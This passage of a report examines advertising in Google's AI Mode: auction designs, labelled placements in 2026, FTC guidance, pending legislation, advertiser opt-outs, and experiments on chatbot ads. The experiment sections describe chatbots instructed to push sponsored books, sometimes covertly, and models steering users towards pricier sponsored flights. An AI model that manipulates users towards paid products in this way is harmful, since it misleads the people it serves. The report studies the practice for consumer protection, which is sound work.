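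LERA preserves the second-price idea by keeping the auction separate from the writing, while LLM-Auction combines the two. LLM-Auction trains the model to prefer answers that score well on both advertiser value and user experience combined, given the question, the user's profile, the candidate ads and the bids. This could produce ads that fit better into the text, but a higher bid can also change the wording of the answer, which makes it harder to tell which parts are advertising.

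*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) proposes a different way to protect the answer. The method divides the text into segments and runs an auction for each, with unpaid content among the options. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the unpaid option for the first segment as three factual sentences in the style of Wikipedia. For each later segment, the researchers gave it the text so far and prompted it to add something new. The test questions were about what to visit in Hawaii and which books resemble *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

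Letting unpaid text compete is sensible and could also work in conversations, where the unpaid option would be a turn without ads. But this auction chooses ads for segments of a single answer. A person can ask a new question or leave between turns but not between segments, so the auction doesn't account for what is lost if the person leaves.

*Sponsored Questions* models something closer to a real conversation, in which advertisers compete over the follow-up questions that the platform suggests. After the first answer about espresso machines, for example, the platform might suggest "Do you mostly make milk drinks?" If the person responds, the platform learns more about what they want, and some advertisers become much more likely to make a sale. A company that sells milk frothers would therefore pay to have the question asked. The auction has to determine how much each advertiser values a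 question before anyone knows what the person wants.

The model assumes that everyone knows how likely each advertiser is to make a sale in each situation, but companies guard those figures, and there may be none for a new kind of question. According to *Sponsored Questions*, most popular search engines also have rules against letting bids or ad revenue influence the searches they suggest, though one Google product lets other websites consider revenue when choosing suggestions for their own pages.

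Oboh reported that Perplexity, a rival AI search company, was testing sponsored follow-up questions in 2025. Perplexity labelled the questions as ads, but its AI wrote them, not the brands. AI Mode also asks users questions, and their replies can help decide which ads fit. There is no evidence that Google sells those questions.

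## Where the ads appear and how they are labelled

Google said in May 2025 that ads might appear below or within AI Mode's answers, but the ones that outside observers found in the following months were at the end. Engadget's *Google is testing ads in AI Mode* describes a November 2025 example from Brodie Clark, a consultant who tracks changes to Google's results. The ads were at the bottom with a "sponsored" label, and otherwise looked much like AI Mode's ordinary links.

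An ad at the end of an answer is fairly easy to recognise because readers learn where to expect it. In 2026 Google began putting ads in the middle of answers too, which made the label more important.

### Placements from May to November 2026

The dates in this table are those of the first reports, so Google may have started showing the ads a little earlier.

| Reported in 2026 | Where the ad was | Where the "Sponsored" label was | Test or launch? |
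| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 May | On a card in a list of recommended products | In small text above or beside the card | Unclear, but Google had just announced a test of a similar format |
| 31 August | In a carousel or single-product block partway through the answer, sometimes with more ads at the foot of the page | With the block | Unclear, as Google announced nothing |
| 15 September | In text with links that looked like the answer | Above the text | Test, according to Schwartz |
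| 29 October | In a carousel that could also hold organic products | In a line above the products that could also read "All products" | Test, according to Google |
| 4 November | In a group of four below the answer | Schwartz doesn't describe it | Unclear |

The May example is the coffee maker that Kaziukenas complained about. According to PPC Land (2026), the paid card had a picture, name, price, star rating and seller, just like the organic cards around it. The answer cited reviewers such as Serious Eats, so a reader could easily have assumed that a reviewer had recommended everything in the list.

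Clark posted a similar example the same day and called it "the biggest step Google has made so far at monetising AI Mode". Search Engine Roundtable (2026) was less sure that it was new, because Google already mixed ads into the organic results of ordinary search. The card may have been a Highlighted Answer, the paid list entry that Google had announced five days earlier, but Google doesn't seem to have confirmed this.

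The evidence for the August placements is two of Clark's screenshots, which Schwartz (2026) published in *Google AI Mode Inline Shopping Carousel Ads & Single Ad Unit* and PPC Land (2026) describes in detail. In the first, someone had asked about bed sheets. The answer explained the difference between percale and sateen weaves, then introduced some options in sateen, percale and bamboo. Those options were a carousel of five paid products, priced from about $260 to $330. The answer then continued with comments from Architectural Digest and YouTube, and ended by asking about the user's budget and whether they sleep hot. Anyone who missed the label would have taken the carousel for AI Mode's own suggestions.

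The second screenshot shows a single pair of Beats headphones in the middle of an answer, on sale from Temu for $134.63. Four bullet points written by Google's AI cover features such as noise cancellation and battery life. A separate carousel at the foot of the page offers the Beats Studio Pro from four other sellers for $198.99 to $348.72. PPC Land notes that the screenshot doesn't establish whether Temu was selling the same product. It probably wasn't, since the bullet points mention Apple's W1 chip and 22 hours of battery life with noise cancellation, which match an older model, the Studio3. If so, the more prominent Temu ad looked like a bargain partly because the carousel prices were for a different model.

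The ads in the September test looked the most like the answer itself. They were ordinary-looking sentences containing links, and only the word "Sponsored" above the text marked them as paid. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode*, thought they looked too organic. When he tried a similar query, he got normal ads below the answer and clearly separate from it, so Google was evidently not showing the new format to everyone.

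In October, Google's heading above some product carousels could read "Sponsored" and "All products", but in one screenshot it read only "All products". Schwartz wrote in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (2026) that he couldn't tell from the screenshots whether the products under "All products" were ads. Google told him that shopping ads can appear alongside organic results within a carousel, and that "All sponsored listings are labeled as 'Sponsored'."

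The four ads that AI Mode showed in November differed from earlier ads more in number than in design. According to Schwartz, AI Mode had generally shown one or two ads for a query, and sometimes three. The four ads appeared after the answer, as did the two carousels in his own test two days later.

### Ads with an explanation by Gemini

Google announced in May that Conversational Discovery ads and Highlighted Answers would both include an "independent AI explainer", a short text that Gemini writes from information it gathers about the product. The text appears beside the advertiser's own material. Google said the explainers would build trust and that it would continue to label the ads clearly as "Sponsored". It also announced AI-powered Shopping ads for ordinary search, in which Gemini selects a retailer's most relevant products, such as espresso machines, and writes an explanation for each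 shopper.

A Highlighted Answer appears in the same list as organic recommendations, so users must rely mainly on the label to tell them apart. Position may help more with Conversational Discovery ads. According to Shopifreaks' *Google testing new AI-generated ad formats in AI Mode* (2026), a brief trade summary, the AI-generated ads appear below AI Mode's responses.

The Temu ad seems to have been an early version of such an explainer. A line under its bullet points stated that AI responses about ads "are generated independently". PPC Land takes this to mean that the text is separate from the reasoning behind the rest of the answer. Google's May announcement suggests that it means independent of the advertiser. A shopper could also read it as the much stronger claim that the text is impartial.

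The explainer probably isn't impartial in that sense. Google normally gets paid if the shopper clicks, and it told advertisers that the explainers in Shopping ads would highlight "why your product may be the right choice". An impartial adviser would sometimes conclude that the product was the wrong choice. Shopifreaks reports that advertisers can also use AI Brief to emphasise or remove phrases in Conversational Discovery ads, though it's unclear whether this affects the explainer or only the rest of the ad. The "Sponsored" label gives shoppers a reason to be cautious, but the word "independently" may make them less so.

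### What the Federal Trade Commission asks for

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Its main guidance on ads in search predates AI Mode, but its staff wrote it to keep applying as technology changes.

FTC staff first wrote to search engines about paid results in 2002. They wrote again in June 2013, to Google, six other general search engines and 17 specialised ones, because ads had become harder to distinguish from other results. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry* (2013) that the background shading had become fainter and the type smaller. The staff asked for labels and visual cues that people would notice and understand. According to the FTC, they also said ads should be clearly distinguishable whatever form search might take in future, so the guidance very likely covers AI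 Mode.

The FTC's 2013 letters left the design of ad disclosures to the search companies. Engle (2013), the FTC official who signed them, asked specialised search engines either to distinguish ads from natural results or to make the role of payment clear in some other way. She told Search Engine Land that these were general recommendations and that what mattered was whether consumers understood (*FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines*).

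The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) covers native advertising, ads that resemble the material around them. The FTC judges such an ad by its "net impression", the overall message a reasonable person takes from it. An ad can be deceptive even if every claim in it is true, because people give more weight to advice they believe is independent. Misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough to make an ad deceptive.

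A label doesn't always make an ad recognizable. In 1967 the FTC considered a newspaper column that advertised local restaurants in the style of a feature article. The FTC suggested adding the word "ADVERTISEMENT", but warned that an ad could copy an article so exactly that the caption would become meaningless.

In a separate guide for businesses, FTC staff give more practical advice:

- Put the label in front of or above the ad, near whatever people look at first. If that is a picture, the label may need to be on the picture.
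- If a group mixes ads with other items, label each ad individually.
- If one label covers several ads, add a border or shading to show which items it covers.
- Use the same term for ads throughout the site.

The staff list "Ad", "Paid Advertisement" and "Sponsored Advertising Content" among the terms that people are likely to understand. They warn that "Sponsored by" followed by a company's name may suggest that the company only funded the content. Google's label, "Sponsored", falls between the clearer terms and the ambiguous one, though many people will know it from ordinary search.

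The guide is informal advice, and following it doesn't protect a company from legal action. A comparison with it can show where Google is taking a risk, but not whether it has broken the law.

### How the placements compare with the guidance

The mixed carousel in October is the easiest to judge, because the staff specifically advise against using one label for a group that contains both ads and other items. The design went against that advice if "Sponsored" appeared only in the heading, but it may have complied if every paid card also had its own label. Google's statement that it labels all sponsored listings is consistent with either design. Schwartz's confusion suggests that only the heading was labelled, and he has far more practice at spotting Google's ads than most shoppers.

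The coffee maker ad in May resembles one of the FTC staff's examples, in which a magazine publishes an unpaid article with pictures of 20 beautiful holiday destinations and a hotel pays to add its resort as the 21st. Because the hotel's picture looks like part of the article, it probably needs its own clear and prominent label. Google did label the coffee maker, but it is unclear whether the label was prominent enough. Kaziukenas noticed it, but he follows digital advertising closely, and the FTC would want to know whether ordinary users would notice it too.

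The carousel of bed sheets contained only ads, so one label could be enough if a border or shading marked off the group. PPC Land found little besides the label to separate the August ads from unpaid material. The sentence introducing the products made the ads even harder to distinguish because it sounded like part of the answer.

The text links in September raise the 1967 problem. Their label was above the ad, as recommended, but a label there can't show where the ad ends. Readers also need to see that if the ad has the same type, layout and tone as the answer.

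The four ads in November fit the guidance best. A reader can finish the answer before reaching them, and their position is a second clue that they are ads. If all four shared one label, they would still need a border or something similar.

Responsibility for labelling an ad is harder to assign in AI Mode than in a magazine. FTC staff tell advertisers to make sure people can identify their ads before clicking, and they extend this duty to everyone who helps create or present an ad. In AI Mode, Google decides where the ad goes and may write part of it, so the seller of the bed sheets probably never saw the sentence that introduced them.

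### When the label comes back at every turn

When ads appear in several turns of a conversation, each one needs its own label. The FTC has dealt with a similar problem in infomercials, which are long television ads made to look like ordinary programmes. In nearly every such case, it ordered the company to tell viewers at the start that they were watching a paid advertisement, and to repeat this each time it explained how to order. By the same reasoning, a label at turn 1 can't cover an ad at turn 4, because that label will have scrolled off the screen.

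Since October 2025, ordinary Google search has kept the heading "Sponsored results" at the top of the screen while a person scrolls through a group of text ads, and has offered a button to hide the group. This works because the ads are in one block. In a conversation that alternates between answers and ads, a fixed heading would have to disappear and return at every turn, or it would end up above text that isn't an ad.

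Repetition could help people recognise ads if Google kept them in the same place. After seeing an ad carousel below each of the first two answers, a reader will probably expect another below the third. But if the next ad is inside a list of recommendations, the reader may trust the list more because they have learned to expect ads at the end. Repeated labels may also become easier to ignore, but experiments would need to test this.

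A subtler problem arises when the user asks about an advertised product. In Schwartz's conversation about foldable phones, the Motorola Razr+ appeared only as an ad. If he had then asked, "Is the Razr+ any good?", AI Mode could have written an ordinary answer without a "Sponsored" label, since nobody had paid for that answer. But the phone was in the conversation only because someone had paid for the ad. Google hasn't said whether it would label such an answer, and the FTC's guidance on search and native ads doesn't cover this.

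The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act*, a bill in Congress proposed by Representative Seth Magaziner (2026), would let users ask whether payment had influenced any response in the conversation. The bill expressly includes AI-generated search answers. Companies would have to show disclosures before or together with the sponsored content, and keep them when a user saves or shares the conversation.

The bill also requires disclosures to be "visible without scrolling". A carousel below a long answer would have trouble meeting this requirement, because neither the ad nor its label is on the screen at first. On a strict reading, Google would have to put a notice at the top of every answer with an ad below it. Google could argue that the bill doesn't cover carousels, since it defines a commercial arrangement as one that influences the content of an AI-generated response. Ads that Gemini writes would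 be much harder to exclude. The bill isn't law, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### Are the ads "clearly labelled"?

Google maintains that the ads in AI Mode are clearly labelled. In an older statement about ordinary search, it said that it relies on extensive user testing to keep ad labels prominent, according to ITPro's *Google faces more allegations over misleading ads*. When Google introduced the "Sponsored results" heading, it reported that the new design helped people navigate the top of the page more easily. That finding doesn't show that people recognise the ads.

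Kaziukenas argued that an ad in the middle of a conversation changes how people interpret the answer around it. He didn't deny that the coffee maker ad was labelled, and his criticism would apply even if, as Google says, advertising doesn't affect the substance of its answers. PPC Land adds that a paid product between two recommendations gains credibility from both.

In letters to AI companies in January, Senator Ed Markey warned that ads in chatbots could end up looking identical to the chatbots' own responses (Markey, 2026). He counted OpenAI's plan to keep ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers among the company's "important safeguards". By that standard, Google gave up a safeguard when it moved ads into the body of AI Mode's answers.

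The critics have the better argument about ads inside answers. Google has mostly shown in its replies that a label exists, whereas the FTC asks whether people notice and understand it. Google has a much stronger case for the carousels below answers, which include the only ads after follow-up questions that anyone has documented in detail.

Google doesn't necessarily profit from making ads look organic. Schwartz expected the text links in September to get fewer clicks than normal ads, because people seldom click on links in AI responses. If he's right, Google has a financial reason to drop that format. It has less reason to drop paid product cards, which can be eye-catching and still look just like the organic cards beside them.

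If payment changed the answer itself, a label on the ads wouldn't be enough. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which an AI company may be deceiving people if it deliberately steers answers towards undisclosed goals. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that a disclosure would have to be prominent and couldn't be buried in the terms of service. The FTC was mainly concerned with ideological goals, but the same reasoning seems to apply to hidden payments.

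TechFreedom, a Washington think tank, opposes broad FTC control over AI answers. Its *Comments FTC AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) argues that most AI answers are non-commercial speech, whose accuracy the FTC has never policed, but accepts that product advice may be deceptive if it rests on a hidden financial interest.

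## What experiments show about ads in chatbot answers

Researchers have tested whether people recognise ads in a chatbot's answers and whether those ads change what they choose. Most of the tests used ads that a model writes into its own sentences, whereas the ads documented under follow-up answers in AI Mode are labelled product cards below a finished answer. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes a spectrum that runs from separate, labelled blocks, through sponsored links among an answer's sources, to ads blended into the answer itself. Google's carousels below answers are near the separate, labelled end, and its paid entries in lists of recommendations are closer to the blended end. Even sound results on blended ads may therefore be of little use for understanding carousels.

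### Do people notice the ads?

An early experiment suggests that people often see a brand in a chatbot's answer without realising it's an ad. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and had 179 people in the United States use it for about half an hour on tasks such as writing a story or planning meals. The participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. One group saw no ads. For a second group, the chatbot mentioned brands in its answers, choosing them to suit the topic and the person's apparent interests. A third group saw the same kind of ads, with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of the answer.

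Depending on the group, 67% to 88% of people shown ads noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of the 58 people shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four clicked on it.

The finding about brands doesn't apply to Google's carousels, because a card with a picture, a price and a seller is much harder to mistake for ordinary prose. The finding about the label applies a little better. Many people overlooked the label even though the chatbot advertised products about eight times per conversation on average. Repeating an easily missed label at every turn may therefore not be enough to make people notice it.

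The largest experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that showed its recommendations in a carousel. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The researchers picked one in five books at random to be "sponsored", so a person who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

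| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first in the carousel, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote the sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

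For the detection score, the researchers asked people whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

The cards in the neutral carousel had no labels, so people had only the order of the books to go on. The 3.6% for that carousel therefore can't show that they would overlook a "Sponsored" heading. The 35.1% doesn't measure how many people saw the labels, because someone could see a label, consider it fair and answer that the chatbot wasn't biased. Salvi and colleagues suspect that something like this happened.

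### Do the ads change what people choose?

In the book experiment, telling the model to promote sponsored books raised their share of choices by 34 percentage points compared with a neutral carousel, which listed them first without promoting them. Their share in the neutral carousel was only 4.4 points higher than in search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 10, so a moderate effect is still possible.

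The neutral carousel is the closest match to Google's ads, but there are three differences:

- It had no labels. Labels would probably make the effect smaller.
- It was the chatbot's recommendation, and it mixed sponsored books with others. In Schwartz's test, people would have read a full unpaid answer before they reached a row that held only ads. This should also weaken the effect.
- The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, while Google tries to choose ads that suit the person, which should make the effect stronger.

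None of the five groups saw a labelled carousel with neutral descriptions, which is the version that would say most about multiturn ads.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but their data don't rule out an effect. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the labels and the warning, and the data are compatible with anything from a cut of more than 12 points to a slight rise. The comparison also isn't strictly randomised, because the researchers recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one. The results suggest that labels may help somewhat but don't come close to cancelling out a strong sales pitch.

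The models' sales tactics are relevant to Google's newer ad formats. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and they talked down the alternatives. Caveats about the other books were most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored one, followed by flat descriptions of the other books. Flattery of the sponsored book was almost universal and had no clear link to people's choices. The models chose their own tactics, so these correlations don't establish that the tactics caused the choices.

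This result would apply to the Gemini-written explainers in Google's new ads if Gemini favoured the paid product in the same way. There is no evidence that Google instructs it to do so. Outsiders could check whether Gemini writes more text, or fewer caveats, about paid products than about unpaid ones in the same answer. The carousels in Schwartz's test had no such text, so the 61% figure doesn't apply to them.

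It's less clear whether the people who chose sponsored books were worse off. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. People persuaded to pick a sponsored book apparently valued it about as much as others valued theirs. But the books cost $7.40 on average and the sponsored ones were no worse than the rest, so the experiment can't show what happens when the sponsored product is expensive, such as a $2,000 phone, or worse than the alternatives.

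### Does trust fall?

Tang and colleagues found that people rated chatbot answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. When the chatbot disclosed the ads, people found it less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that judged its ads only by users' ratings would therefore have a reason to hide them, which is one argument for leaving decisions about labelling to regulators. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, also conclude that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising.

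In the book experiment, after people first chose between the book and the dollar, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three groups with a sales pitch, including the one that had seen labels all along. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral carousel. The 1.2-point drop with the search page was not significant. People may mind paid placement more in a chat than on a search page, though the gap between the neutral carousel and the search page is small.

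Google labels the ads from the start, so its users don't get the same unpleasant surprise. They might get a version of it if they noticed only at turn 4 that a product they had been discussing since turn 1 came from an ad. Something close to this happened in the chatbot study, where at least 27 of the 119 people who saw ads went on to ask the chatbot about an advertised product, with questions such as "is ted-ed affordable". Such follow-up questions are evidently common enough that Google needs a policy on how to label the answers.

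All of these results come from single sessions with paid participants. They can't show whether people trust AI Mode less after months of seeing ads in it, which is the effect that would matter most to Google.

### Does it matter where or when the ad appears?

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that people prefer a labelled ad to come after the answer. The researchers took 258 conversations and put a matching ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. People compared two versions at a time on six criteria, including how smoothly the text read, how trustworthy it felt and overall preference. They did this for both labelled and unlabelled ads, producing 18,576 judgments.

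The table gives the overall preference scores. The four scores in each column add up to 1, so a score of 0.25 would mean people had no preference for or against that position.

| Position of the ad | Labelled | Unlabelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the answer | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Early in the answer | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Late in the answer | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| After the answer | 0.36 | 0.28 |

When ads are labelled, people would prefer an ad after the answer to one late in the answer in about 59% of the comparisons where they had a preference. Without labels, they would more often prefer the ad late in the answer, presumably because an unlabelled ad reads more smoothly inside the text. People also said they would be most likely to click on a labelled ad if it came after the answer. This suggests that Google loses little by keeping its labelled ads at the end.

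That finding probably applies to carousels too, but this is uncertain because *LLMAdBench* tested ads written as short passages of text, about 25 words long, and not a separate block of ads. The researchers also asked people which ad they would click on rather than counting clicks. Because every version contained an ad, the scores show which position people disliked least, but not how much they disliked having an ad.

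Some of the 258 conversations had earlier turns, but the researchers moved the ad only within the latest answer. No published user study seems to vary the turn at which an ad appears, so nobody outside the companies that run these ads can say whether an ad at turn 4 is more annoying, more persuasive or easier to overlook than one at turn 1.

The closest evidence comes from a live experiment by Microsoft. *AdsWorldEngine*, the system with an Opportunity Gate that decides at each turn whether to show ads, ran in Microsoft Copilot for 20 days. It raised revenue per mille, a standard measure of ad income, by 22% and ad coverage, roughly how often ads appear, by 74%. So choosing turns carefully doesn't have to mean showing fewer ads. These figures measure Microsoft's gains, but not whether people trusted Copilot less or stopped asking questions sooner.

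A proper study would randomly assign people, before they start, to see their first ad at turn 1, 2, 3 or 4, or never, and would count everyone in each group, including those who left early. If researchers looked only at people who reached turn 4, they would be studying the most patient or interested users and might conclude that late ads do no harm. The study would also need to be large, because if 60% of people continue after each turn, as in the espresso example, only 216 out of 1,000 will reach turn 4.

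Simulated users would be cheaper, but so far they are a poor substitute for real ones. Ai and colleagues gave the same comparisons to eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even the most consistent model's answers conflicted in about a quarter of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. Newer models may do better.

### Could AI Mode steer people towards topics that sell?

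The experiments so far concern ads that appear after a person has raised a subject. AI Mode can also influence the subject by asking questions, since the person's reply becomes the next turn. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Follow-Up Questionnaire Style*, reported on 30 November that Google was testing questions with a list of replies to choose from. People may accept a ready-made reply more easily than they would think of it themselves.

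The argument about incentives is that Google has a financial reason to prefer follow-up questions that lead to ads, because some subjects attract far more advertisers than others. If someone asks why their coffee tastes bitter, AI Mode could ask how long they brew it or which grinder they use. The second question is more likely to lead to an ad for a grinder. If Google tested two ways of generating questions and kept the one that brought in more revenue, the questions could shift towards shopping without anyone at the company deciding to manipulate users. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* argues more broadly that advertising could push AI companies towards manipulation, and includes AI Mode among its examples.

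*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites tests of 23 models in which most recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after mild encouragement from the company running the chatbot. A short request for a table was a partial remedy, countering the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. The tests show what a company could make a chatbot do, but they did not cover questions and are not evidence of what Google does.

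The incentive is also more complicated than it seems. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, by researchers at Google and Purdue University, gives an example about running shoes. A user runs on trails or roads and is either a beginner or experienced, with all four combinations equally likely. One company sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. Another sells road shoes for beginners and values a sale at $30. If the platform has no information about the user, each company has a 30% chance of a sale, so the ad is worth $15 to the first and $9 to the second.

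Now suppose the platform asks whether the user runs on trails. If the user does, the trail company's chance of a sale doubles to 60% and the ad is worth $30 to it. If not, the ad is worth $18 to the road company. The average is $24, which is $9 more than without the question. Yet in a simple second-price auction, the platform earns less. Without the question, the trail company would have paid $9, the value of the ad to its rival. With the question, the losing company has no chance of a sale and bids nothing, so the winner pays nothing. The platform would need a minimum price to benefit, and Google has minimum scores that can act as one.

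Someone shopping for shoes would have seen an ad anyway, but someone asking about bitter coffee might not have, so any ad that follows from a question about their grinder is extra revenue. Google's incentive to steer a conversation toward products is therefore strongest when the conversation isn't yet about shopping, and critics should look there first. But a good barista might also ask about the grinder. Because a question can be both useful and profitable, its wording alone can't show why AI Mode asked it.

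### Google's reply, and what would count as evidence

Google says it keeps ads and answers separate. Asked in October 2025 whether companies that buy ads get better treatment in AI recommendations, Google vice president Robby Stein said "it doesn't use ads information," PPC Land reports. Dan Taylor, another Google executive, told Digiday that the company's core principle was to keep ads clearly identified and separate from organic content, though he had "no idea" how their appearance would evolve.

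Some outside evidence supports Stein. The software company SE Ranking found text ads on 29.45% of about 50,000 US commercial searches, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries*. Advertisers with paid placements rarely got more citations in the answers or higher organic rankings. This makes it unlikely that buying an ad generally gets the advertiser mentioned in the answer, but the study didn't test AI Mode's questions to users.

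Stein and Taylor didn't address the follow-up questions either. A system could write them without access to any bids and still favour profitable subjects, if Google had selected that system partly for the revenue it produced. A clear statement that Google doesn't use ad revenue when it trains, tests or selects follow-up questions would answer the argument much more directly. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* says that letting advertisers influence a conversation requires "utmost care", and it makes no claims about the plans of the researchers' employers.

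Schwartz's conversation isn't evidence of steering. The ads for cases appeared after he answered AI Mode's question about his current phone, but he brought up cases himself. The question was also a natural one to ask someone choosing a phone. Even if AI Mode had suggested a case, one conversation couldn't show that it would have asked something else without ads.

Researchers would need that comparison to show steering, and the planned launch of ads in the United Kingdom is a good opportunity to make it. They could ask AI Mode the same opening questions there before and after the ads arrive, including many questions with no obvious product in them. People who don't know the dates could then judge how many of the questions AI Mode asks in return lead towards a purchase. The researchers should do the same in the United States over the same period, in case a new model changes AI Mode's questions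 everywhere. If about 30% of its questions normally lead towards a purchase and ads raise this to 40%, the researchers would need roughly 700 conversations in each country in each period to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

A rise in the UK alone would be strong evidence that ads had changed the questions, though Google might have launched other shopping features there at the same time. Finding no rise would be evidence against steering but wouldn't rule it out, since Google could have tuned the questions in the United States and then used them worldwide. Google's internal records would be more conclusive, especially the results of its tests of follow-up questions and the measures it used to pick the winners. Google would be steering users if it picked a version because it earned more, even though users found it less helpful.

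## Why US advertisers cannot opt out of AI Mode

An advertiser that doubts that its ads in AI Mode lead to any sales has no simple way to remove them. In the United States, Search, Shopping and Performance Max campaigns are automatically eligible for AI Mode, and Google offers no setting that removes their ads from AI Mode while keeping them in ordinary search. Pausing the campaigns also removes the ads from ordinary search.

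"No, you can't opt out of serving ads in AI Overviews," Google tells advertisers in its older help page, and it gives a similar answer to anyone who wants to advertise only there. For AI Mode, Rijo reported on 22 November that US advertisers can't withdraw their campaigns separately. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Ads Exact & Phrase Match Eligible For AI Overviews & AI Mode*, quotes the help page that Google rewrote on 28 October, which now covers both products. The rules he quotes are about which keywords qualify, and none of them lets advertisers opt out. All of this evidence suggests that advertisers can't opt out of either product, though it is a little less direct for AI Mode.

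Advertisers also can't opt out in the ten countries that Google added in October, according to Rijo, and PPC Land found no opt-out from ads in AI Overviews outside the United States. Whether an ad can appear presumably depends on where the person searching is. A British company that advertises to Americans can probably appear in AI Mode already, even if Google hasn't yet launched the ads in Britain.

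### Why earlier reports gave a stricter rule

For more than a year, advertisers read reports that their ads could appear in AI Mode only if they used broad match, AI Max or Performance Max. Those reports often mixed up the rule for appearing in AI Mode with the rule for using its newest ad formats.

Google has loosened its rules on which Search campaigns can show ads in AI Mode. At first, campaigns had to use broad match, with or without AI Max. Google promoted AI Max so heavily that some advertisers thought it was required. Google's Ginny Marvin confirmed in May 2026 that broad match was enough, according to TechWyse's *Google Ads Liaison Ginny Marvin Clarifies AI Max, AI Search Eligibility*. In the autumn, Google also made exact and phrase match eligible, but only for questions with direct commercial intent.

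Marvin said in September that Google had designed AI Max and Performance Max to reach its latest formats, such as Highlighted Answers. PPC Land takes this to mean that no other campaigns can use those formats. If so, a shop that relies on exact match could still have a text ad in AI Mode, but not a paid entry in a list of recommendations.

Google removed the closest thing advertisers had to an opt-out when it loosened the entry rule. Until September 2026, advertisers could stay out of AI Mode by running only Search campaigns with exact and phrase match. PPC Land describes this as the main way they kept their budgets out of AI answers they hadn't chosen.

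Advertisers could once keep an ad out of AI Overviews by accident, because an exact match keyword could stop the same keyword in broad match from triggering an ad there. Marvin said in December 2025 that this no longer happened, Search Engine Land reported.

### What the partial controls can do

Advertisers can still keep some of their ads out of AI Mode with ordinary settings that act on words, products or prices. But these settings also apply to ordinary search, and none of them lets an advertiser choose which turns of a conversation its ads appear in.

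A shop that uses "cheap" as a negative keyword loses bargain hunters in ordinary search as well as in AI Mode. An advertiser could come closest to controlling follow-ups by blocking phrases that people seldom type outside a conversation, such as "is there a cheaper one". This would block very few ordinary searches, but people can ask that question in too many ways to block them all. It's also unclear whether Google compares negative keywords with the words the person typed or with a fuller version that it infers from earlier turns. Michael Hulsmann of the firm SearchSavior has complained that Google's matching keeps getting looser while negative keywords stay strict, so a blocked search can return under a different term.

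Limiting a Search campaign to exact and phrase match should keep its ads away from exploratory questions, but not from direct queries like "iphone duo case". The advertiser also loses the ordinary search traffic that broad match would have brought in. Shopping campaigns have no keywords, so match types don't apply to them.

Exact match does not guarantee tight matching either. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce analysed 383 million impressions from online shops in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By July 2026, only about 71% of exact match impressions came from searches that truly matched the keyword, down from nearly 100% in the first half of 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Study* (2025) reports that Ryan had earlier analysed a million AI Max impressions and concluded that AI Max "broad-matchifies" exact and phrase keywords. An advertiser that wants tight matching should therefore check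 that AI Max is off.

Turning off AI Max ends its extra matching, but any broad match keywords stay eligible for AI Mode. Some advertisers may have AI Max without having asked for it, because on 1 September 2026 Google began converting campaigns to AI Max if they used automatically created ad text or a campaign-wide broad match setting.

Google and outside testers disagree about how much an advertiser loses by turning off AI Max. Google usually claims 14% more conversions with it, and has claimed 27% for campaigns that mostly use exact and phrase match. In April 2026 it gave an average of 7%, but PPC Land points out that this figure compares all of AI Max with its search matching alone, so it leaves out any gain from the matching itself. Outside tests have been less favourable. In a four-month test by Xavier Mantica, each conversion cost $100.37 through AI Max and $43.97 through phrase match.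 One advertiser's test is limited evidence, but Smarter Ecommerce's larger study also found a worse return, so retailers in particular may lose little by switching AI Max off.

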